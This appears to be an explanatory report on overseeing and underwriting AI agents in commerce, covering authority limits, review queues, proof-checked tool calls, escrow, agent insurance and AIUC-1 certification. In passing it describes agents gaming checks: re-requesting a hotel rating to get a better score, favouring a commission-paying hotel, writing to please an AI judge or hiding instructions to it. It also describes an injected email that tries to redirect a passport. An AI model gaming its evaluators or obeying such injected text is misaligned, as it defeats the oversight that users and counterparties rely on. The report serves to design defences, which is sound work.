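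The person restoring an agent's authority needs more evidence than a short run of successes. If an agent handles 20 orders without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 2% would take 149 orders without a mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping a separate record for each kind of act, including what the reviewer changed and whether the company later had to undo the act. If reviewers approve more work unchanged while more of it has to be undone, the agent shouldn't get more authority.

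It seems best to let the system tighten limits automatically but require a person to restore any that it tightened because the agent made mistakes. If software can check that the cause of a restriction is gone, the restriction can end automatically, provided that the company approved this arrangement beforehand. For example, if the agent can't promise dates because the stock system is down, the restriction can end when the stock system is back. Whenever the system tightens a limit, it should also send a message listing the open obligations affected, or the cut to €5,000 may itself cause a late delivery.

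### How many questions people can answer

Every trigger adds work for the people who review the agent's decisions. Suppose the agent performs 200 acts a day, and each of the seven triggers independently fires on 3% of them. At least one trigger then fires on about 19% of acts, or about 38 a day. At six minutes each, reviewing them takes almost four hours.

If the managers have only two hours a day, they can answer 20 questions and the other 18 wait. After five days, about 90 questions are waiting, and a new one takes more than four days to reach the front. The deadline formula allowed only two days, so the chair warning would come too late even if it went out on 20 March. Urgent questions therefore need their own queue, or the queue should at least be sorted by deadline.

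*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes an assistant that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she checked every message, she would lose the benefit of the assistant. Her attention would also drift as unusual cases became familiar. The paper recommends setting escalation conditions in advance and revising them after reviewing what the assistant did.

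Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in.

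A 93% approval rate may mean that users are careless or that most requests are harmless. A company can find out which by occasionally sending its reviewers a request they should reject, such as an invoice with the wrong bank account, with the payment disabled. If they approve half of these, the approvals are mostly habit, and the company should send fewer requests with better evidence.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises companies to define checkpoints that require human approval, particularly for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. These checkpoints come before an action, so companies still need a separate trigger for deadlines.

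Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *Making Agents More Consistent* summarizes the article as requiring that oversight suit the system's risk, autonomy and context, and that people be able to intervene and override the system. An agent that sells office furniture would not normally count as high-risk, but the wholesaler has its own reasons to want a person who can stop the agent.

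### The chair contract from sale to delivery

When the wholesaler buys the chairs from a manufacturer, a replacement takes nine days: six for the new supplier to reach the warehouse and three for unloading and transport.

| Date | Event | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | The buyer orders 200 chairs for €18,000 | Authority limits: €20,000 per order, €60,000 open in total, damages of at most 10% | Pass, with €56,000 now open |
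| 3 March | The agent wants to promise 31 March | Gate on delivery dates: the manufacturer has confirmed 200 chairs for 24 March, and transport takes three days | Allow and reserve the chairs |
| 3 March | Another customer orders desks for €6,000 | Limit on the total, then the value trigger | The sales manager declines the order |
| 12 March | The head of sales tells the agent to drop the buyer's delivery | Gate on cancellations: only the buyer or its nominee may release the wholesaler | The delivery stays due |
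| 17 March | The manufacturer reports the delay | Deadline trigger | The purchasing manager gets the options and has until 19 March |
| 19 March | The manager approves the replacement | Gate on purchases: the supplier, quantity and extra €900 match the approval | The agent orders the chairs |
| 25 March | The chairs reach the warehouse and the agent books a truck for €600 | Limit on transport: €1,000 per order | Pass, and a program finds the booking that evening |
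| 27 March | The truck is ready to leave | Gate on deliveries: the delivery is still due, and the address and quantity are right | Allow |
| 28 March | The buyer signs for 200 undamaged chairs | Obligation register | The delivery is performed and no damages are due |

The wholesaler pays €900 instead of €1,260 and keeps its promise to the buyer. The early warning also leaves time to act if people don't answer. If the purchasing manager doesn't answer on 19 March, the question goes to a deputy, who has until the 21st. If the deputy doesn't answer either, the agent can order the replacement on 22 March, as long as the wholesaler has already authorized it to spend up to €1,000 extra in such a case. The chairs would then arrive on 31 March, the last day allowed. A first warning on 20 March would leave time for the manager to answer but no time to ask the deputy.

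## Enforcement both parties can rely on: escrow, proofs and insurance

The buyer got its chairs on 28 March because the wholesaler's controls worked, but it couldn't have known in advance that they would. It can't inspect the wholesaler's gates, and a manager could switch one off without telling anyone. The gates also mainly protect the wholesaler. A rule against selling below cost doesn't help a buyer that needs 200 chairs by the end of the month.

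If the wholesaler doesn't deliver the chairs, the buyer can sue, but a lawsuit is slow and may recover little if the wholesaler has run out of money. Some arrangements don't depend on either side's goodwill. A neutral system can block acts that break the contract, a third party can hold the price until the work is done, and an insurer can pay if it isn't. Only the first directly stops a breach, while the other two mainly determine who bears the cost.

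### A proof with every act

Ciliberto and colleagues designed the neutral system, which they call proof-carrying contracts. Before each tool call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the call complies with the contract. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and makes the call only if the proof is correct. The agent runs inside the Airlock and can reach the outside world only through the contract's tools.

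Anyone can host an Airlock, because its software is open and the parties can verify which version is running before they sign. Neither has to trust the other's agent.

In the travel contract, where a family hires a travel agency's AI agent, the terms are:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Clauses, which must hold at every moment | At most €2,000 committed, including fees; the passport goes only to the consulate; every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10 |
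| Goal | Confirmed hotel bookings for three nights, and a visa |
| Custody | The Airlock holds the passport and €300 for the agency |
| Expert | An AI model with a fixed prompt, which rates hotels from photos and reviews |
| Settlement | The agency gets the €300 once its agent proves that it has met the goal |
| Refund | The family gets the €300 back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass |

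The €300 is an escrow, money that a third party holds until agreed conditions are met. It is separate from the €2,000 travel budget. The contract starts only once the escrow is in the Airlock and the clauses hold.

### One rejected booking and one accepted

Each tool comes with a description, D, of everything that can happen while it runs. If the agent makes a call with input i when the situation is s, it has to prove that

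for every s′: D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′)

In words, every situation s′ that the call could lead to must satisfy the clauses, C. Some facts are hidden from the agent, such as what is in the passport, so the proof must hold for every situation that fits what the agent can see. The agent must also show that the description covers the call, because a call with no described outcomes would pass automatically.

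In the paper's illustrative session, the agency's agent first tries to book Hotel Belvedere for €260 because the hotel pays the agency a commission. The expert hasn't rated the Belvedere, so the booking would break the third clause. No correct proof exists, so the Airlock rejects the call. The agent then asks for a rating and gets a 5. It asks again to try for a higher rating and gets the same recorded 5.

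Next it asks about Hotel Aurora, which gets an 8, and requests the first night there for €900. The booking could fail, which changes nothing, or succeed, with these results:

- Commitments rise from €0 to €900, which is below €2,000.
- The hotel's rating is 8, which is above 7.
- The passport stays where it is.

Every possible outcome satisfies the clauses, so the proof succeeds and the Airlock makes the booking. That leaves €1,100 for the other two nights. Two more nights at €900 each would bring the total to €2,700, so the agent has to find somewhere cheaper.

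The family didn't have to set a nightly limit, and the agent can divide the budget however it likes, provided it can justify each step. These clauses need only arithmetic and a few lookups, so a fixed-rule gate run by the agency could also check them. But the agency could change that gate, unlike this one. Proofs can also handle clauses too complicated for a program to decide unaided, because the agent does the hard work of finding the argument and the Airlock only checks it.

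Later in the session, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a new address. The Airlock blocks the call because the address isn't the consulate's; it doesn't detect that the email is an attack. It also blocks payment to the agency while the visa is pending. Once the visa arrives, the €300 goes out without the family's approval, so the family can't withhold a fee the agency has earned.

### What the proofs guarantee

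Ciliberto and colleagues prove, under assumptions that don't concern the agent's behaviour, that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The contract can settle only if the agent has met the goal, and it can end early only for an agreed reason. If there is a deadline, settlement or termination begins by then.

None of these measures ensures that the agent books the trip. An agent that does nothing for 30 days complies with every clause, and the family gets its €300 back but has no trip. The proofs also don't guarantee that a payment, once started, reaches the agency's account.

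The refund covers only the agency's €300 fee. If the agent books three hotel nights for €1,900 and the consulate then refuses the visa, the family gets the fee back but may still owe the hotels €1,900. The agency has done most of the work and earns nothing, because of a decision it didn't control. The contract could protect the family by allowing only refundable hotels until the visa arrives. It could also split the fee, with €150 for the bookings and €150 for the visa, so that the agency is paid for the bookings even if the visa is refused.

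### The tools, the written contract and the judge

The guarantees depend on the tools' descriptions being complete. In the travel contract, the booking amount is supposed to cap everything the hotel charges. If a hotel adds €40 of city tax at the desk, the Airlock may record €2,000 while the family pays €2,040. The proof would be correct for the recorded amount, which omits the tax. A payment card that declines anything above the booked amount would make the description true, though the family might then have a dispute with the hotel.

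Records also have to stay true over time. "The hotel confirmed the room on 5 March" is still true if the hotel cancels on 6 March, but "the family has a room" is not. However, if the goal requires only a past confirmation, the agency can collect its fee even after the hotel cancels the booking.

The written contract can be wrong too. The travel contract's goal is a confirmed hotel for each night, so three hotels in three different towns would satisfy it. It doesn't mention flights, and it lets the agent favour a hotel that pays commission, as long as the hotel scores 7 and fits the budget. A real contract would be longer than this deliberately simple example, but an agent working for the other side has a reason to look for whatever the parties left out. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reusing reviewed templates for common kinds of contract, which should help with omissions that someone has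 met before.

The third weak point is the expert. The parties agree to treat its verdict as the truth, so if it gives a dirty hotel an 8, booking that hotel complies with the contract. Recording each verdict stops the agent from repeatedly submitting the same hotel and evidence until it gets a good one. The agency might still try again with better photos, so the parties should settle where the photos come from.

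These problems are worse when the contract concerns physical goods. An Airlock can hold money and documents, but not goods such as chairs. It could control the warehouse's reservation system, with a clause that keeps 200 chairs reserved for the buyer until delivery, so that the wholesaler's agent couldn't sell them to anyone else. But a warehouse worker could still load the chairs onto the wrong truck, and the records would still show them as reserved.

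### Escrow and the person who decides that the work is finished

Escrow can also work without proofs. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying AI agents and compensating their users. The standard distinguishes jobs that put only the agent's fee at risk from jobs in which the agent handles the user's money.

For a fee-only job, such as writing a report, the two sides sign an agreement that sets the fee, the deadline, the acceptance criteria and how an evaluator will check the work. The user pays the fee into escrow. After the agent delivers, the evaluator compares the result with the agreement, and the escrow pays the agent or refunds the user.

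The chair contract would need an escrow of €18,000. If the buyer deposits the money on 3 March and the chairs arrive on 31 March, locking it up costs the buyer about €138 at 10% interest a year. The escrow can also apply the damages clause without a claim. If the chairs arrive two days late, it can send €17,640 to the wholesaler and return €360 to the buyer.

Somebody still has to establish that the chairs arrived. The buyer could withhold a required signature to get a discount, and the wholesaler could lie if its word were enough to release the money. The carrier's delivery record is better evidence of the date and the number of boxes, but it won't show whether the chairs are scratched. The parties could give the buyer three days to report defects and have an independent inspector examine them.

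Judging whether a market report is thorough or a design is attractive is much harder than counting scratched chairs, and the evaluator's mistakes then determine who gets paid. Suppose an evaluator handles 1,000 reports priced at €1,000 each, and 900 of them are good. If it wrongly rejects 5% of the good reports and wrongly accepts 40% of the bad ones, sellers miss out on €45,000 for good reports and buyers pay €40,000 for bad ones.

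| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 900 good reports | 855 | 45, so the writers lose €45,000 |
| 100 bad reports | 40, so the buyers lose €40,000 | 60 |

The evaluator is right 91.5% of the time, but 45 of its 105 refunds are wrong. Writers who expect wrongful refunds will charge more or stop taking the work.

Today's AI models may do worse as evaluators. In Im's study, where models judged finished conversations, the most lenient model would have released nearly all the fees for failed work, and the strictest would have left most of the good work unpaid. An agent could also write its report to please the judge or hide instructions to the judge in the text.

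The judge's part should therefore be small. The escrow can release half the fee on facts a program can check, such as the delivery date and the number of companies covered, and the other half on the judge's verdict. Either side should be able to appeal to a person. An appeal that costs €50 is reasonable for a €1,000 report but not for a €2 translation, where both sides may have to accept some wrong verdicts.

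### Jobs in which the agent handles the user's money

Escrow doesn't protect money that the agent needs to do the job. An agent that exchanges currency for a user, for example, must receive the currency first and can lose all of it before there is any result to evaluate. For these jobs, Hua and colleagues add an underwriter, which, like an insurer, estimates the risk, charges the user a premium and agrees to repay specified losses up to a limit. The underwriter can also require the company behind the agent to put up collateral, which the company forfeits if the agent causes a loss that the policy penalizes.

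In their example, a user wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The agent's fee is $2, the premium is $0.20 and the collateral is $1. If the agent loses the money, the user gets back the $10 and the $2 fee. The underwriter covers the $10 but keeps the collateral and the premium, so it loses $8.80. At that premium, the underwriter loses money overall if the agent fails in more than about 2.2% of such jobs.

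If the user declines to pay the premium or the company refuses to post collateral, the job can go ahead only if the user explicitly accepts the whole risk. This requirement is useful even for people who don't want insurance, because they learn that their money is unprotected before they hand it over.

The Agentic Risk Standard determines who pays if a purchase goes wrong. It takes effect after the user has authorized the transaction. For example, before any money moves, it can require a valid mandate from AP2, Google's protocol for signed payment limits, to establish that the user allowed the purchase.

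### A simulated market for cover

Hua and colleagues tested such cover in a simulation of 5,000 jobs in which agents handled users' money. The chance of failure varied by agent and averaged 15%. Each user estimated the risk from 100 past jobs and bought cover if the expected loss was higher than the premium. The more collateral the underwriter asked for, the less willing companies were to post it. When a company refused, half the users went ahead without cover and half cancelled.

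The underwriter set its premium with the formula

premium = p × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

Here p is the estimated chance of failure, M is the user's money, D is the collateral and λ is the underwriter's margin. With $100 at stake, a 15% chance of failure and $50 of collateral, the premium without a margin is $7.50. A 60% margin raises it to $12 and a 100% margin to $15. Without cover, the user loses $15 on average, so at a 100% margin the user gains nothing financially by buying it.

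Without a margin, users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their average loss was 61% lower than in a market with no underwriter. With a 100% margin, they bought cover for 12.6% of jobs and the reduction was 24%.

In the run that produced the 61%, however, the underwriter ended 1,412 in debt. An underwriter that charges exactly the expected loss breaks even on average, so without reserves a little bad luck can make it insolvent. With a 10% margin, the underwriter finished 3,419 ahead, and it stayed solvent at every higher margin tested.

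Even when the underwriter stays solvent, the results overstate the benefit of the cover, because the simulation doesn't count premiums as a loss to users. In the $100 example, a covered user is recorded as losing nothing but has paid a $7.50 premium, so the true saving is $7.50 rather than $15. That saving comes from the collateral, and the company that posts it will probably raise its fees. The simulation also counts every covered claim as paid in full, even when the underwriter has no money left.

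The most striking result, a fall of up to 91% in user losses, has the same flaw. It occurred when the underwriter missed most of the risk and sold cover too cheaply. At the extreme, the underwriter ended 67,483 in debt, so real users' claims would have gone unpaid.

Hua and colleagues describe the simulation as a stress test and didn't match its failure rates to real ones, so the 61% isn't a forecast of what a user would save. The simulation shows that the margin matters and that cheap cover can be a warning sign.

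### Why failure rates are hard to estimate

An underwriter needs to know how often agents fail and how much each failure costs. Insurers have decades of records on house fires, and houses change slowly. Agents have short records, and a supplier can replace the underlying model overnight.

A short record leaves an agent's failure rate uncertain. If an agent failed in 2 of its last 100 jobs, the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate is about 0.2% to 7%. For a sale of €18,000 with no collateral and no margin, the fair premium would then be between about €44 and €1,270.

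The rate also depends on the task. Im's agents, for example, made forbidden changes far more often for the airline than for the retailer. Hua and colleagues say the rate also depends on the agent's tools, time pressure and how people use the agent, and they want tests that look for rare, expensive failures as well as average ones. An underwriter that priced cover for the airline from the retailer's record would set the premium far too low.

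Insurance may also change how companies behave. A dishonest company could have its agent complete 100 small jobs perfectly to earn a low premium, then take a large job and keep the money. An honest company with full cover has less reason to pay for good execution gates. Collateral helps with both problems, because the company loses something when its agent fails.

The simulation draws each failure separately, but many companies use the same model, so failures can also come all at once. Suppose an underwriter covers 1,000 jobs of €1,000 each, expects 2% to fail and charges a 60% margin. It collects €32,000 to pay expected claims of €20,000. If a faulty model update raises the failure rate to 10%, claims reach €100,000.

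Some losses have no obvious price. An unauthorized transfer costs the amount transferred, but there is no agreed figure for a leaked passport or a false statement about a customer. An underwriter can cover such losses only by fixing a payout in advance, which may differ greatly from the actual harm.

### Certification and insurance

An insurer that can't measure an agent's failure rate can still check how the company controls the agent. It might require certain controls before offering cover, or lower the premium for companies that have them. A certificate from an outside assessor saves each insurer from doing its own inspection.

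*Response to Consultation*, which the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces one standard for such certificates, AIUC-1. Accredited outside auditors assess a company's controls, and AIUC runs technical tests and issues the certificate.

The standard's main rule on authority, B006, requires safeguards that keep agents from "performing actions beyond intended scope and authorized privileges". Another, D003, applies the same idea to tool calls. Its controls include lists of permitted tools and limits on transactions. The text is less demanding about checks on individual acts and about human approval:

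| Control | Status in AIUC-1 |
|---|---|
| Technical restrictions that keep the agent within its authorized scope | Expected under B006 |
| Alerts when an agent tries to exceed its scope | Expected under B006 |
| A check of each tool call against company policy before it runs | One of several additional safeguards a company may choose under B006 |
| Human approval for sensitive actions | Supplemental control under D003 |
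| Flagging high-risk outputs for human review | Optional requirement C007 |
| A way for users to pause, stop or redirect the agent | Optional requirement C009 |
| Outside tests of tool calls at least every three months | Requirement D004 |

A company could therefore apparently earn the certificate without a person ever approving any of its agent's sales. This may be acceptable, since approving every sale would defeat the purpose of the agent. But a buyer shouldn't assume from the certificate that a manager reviews large orders. The buyer also can't learn from the certificate alone whether the agent's limit is €20,000 or €2 million, because under the rules each company chooses the scope its agent is measured against.

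The outside tests are probably the most useful part for a counterparty. Testers try to make the agent take unauthorized actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its scope. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, an older copy of the requirement, marks these tests as mandatory. With three months between tests, a new model or tool can make the last test irrelevant before the next one. AIUC recommends that financial firms reassess an agent after changes to its model, instructions, tools or transaction authority.

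AIUC also states that certification shouldn't imply a guarantee of safety, and it discloses a commercial interest in outside assessments. It warns that reliance on a few assessors could give many companies the same false confidence. The warning seems right, and it applies to insurers too, because if one test misses a fault, every insurer that relies on the certificate underprices the same risk.

An AIUC-1 certificate also doesn't show that a company is insured. None of the standard's requirements obliges a company to buy insurance, and they mention insurers only among the outsiders who might help after a failure. The buyer of the chairs should ask for the policy itself and check whether it covers late or missing deliveries, up to what amount, and whether the buyer can claim directly. A policy that covers only the wholesaler's own losses may cover those above the AI supplier's liability cap,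 but it pays the buyer nothing.

### If the chairs never come

Suppose the wholesaler goes bankrupt on 30 March without delivering, and the buyer has to pay €19,500 for the same chairs elsewhere. Leaving aside fees, premiums and anything the bankruptcy pays out, the buyer's position depends on what it arranged beforehand:

| Arrangement | Buyer recovers | Extra cost of getting the chairs |
|---|---|---|
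| Paid €18,000 in advance | €0 | €19,500 |
| Paid €18,000 into escrow | €18,000 | €1,500 |
| Escrow, and insurance for the cost of replacement above the first €500 | €19,000 | €500 |

In each of these cases, the buyer still has no chairs on 1 April. Escrow and insurance compensate the buyer for the breach without preventing it, although a wholesaler that gets paid only on delivery has a stronger reason to deliver.

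Prevention matters most when money can't repair the harm. A payout can't get the passport back once it has gone to a stranger, so the family needs the clause that blocks the email. Insurance, by contrast, may be the only protection available against a fire at the chair factory, because no check on the wholesaler's agent can prevent one.

Preventing ordinary mistakes is often cheaper than insuring against them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a year of €600 each, and 1% go to the wrong account and are never recovered, losing €6,000. Insuring all the payments with a 60% margin costs €9,600. A gate that costs €1 per payment and catches 80% of the errors costs €1,000 and leaves €1,200 of losses. The total is €2,200, assuming the gate blocks few valid payments. The wholesaler can absorb the remaining €1,200 itself. It has more reason to insure against a mistake that could cost €200,000,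 even a very unlikely one, because a loss of that size might close the business.
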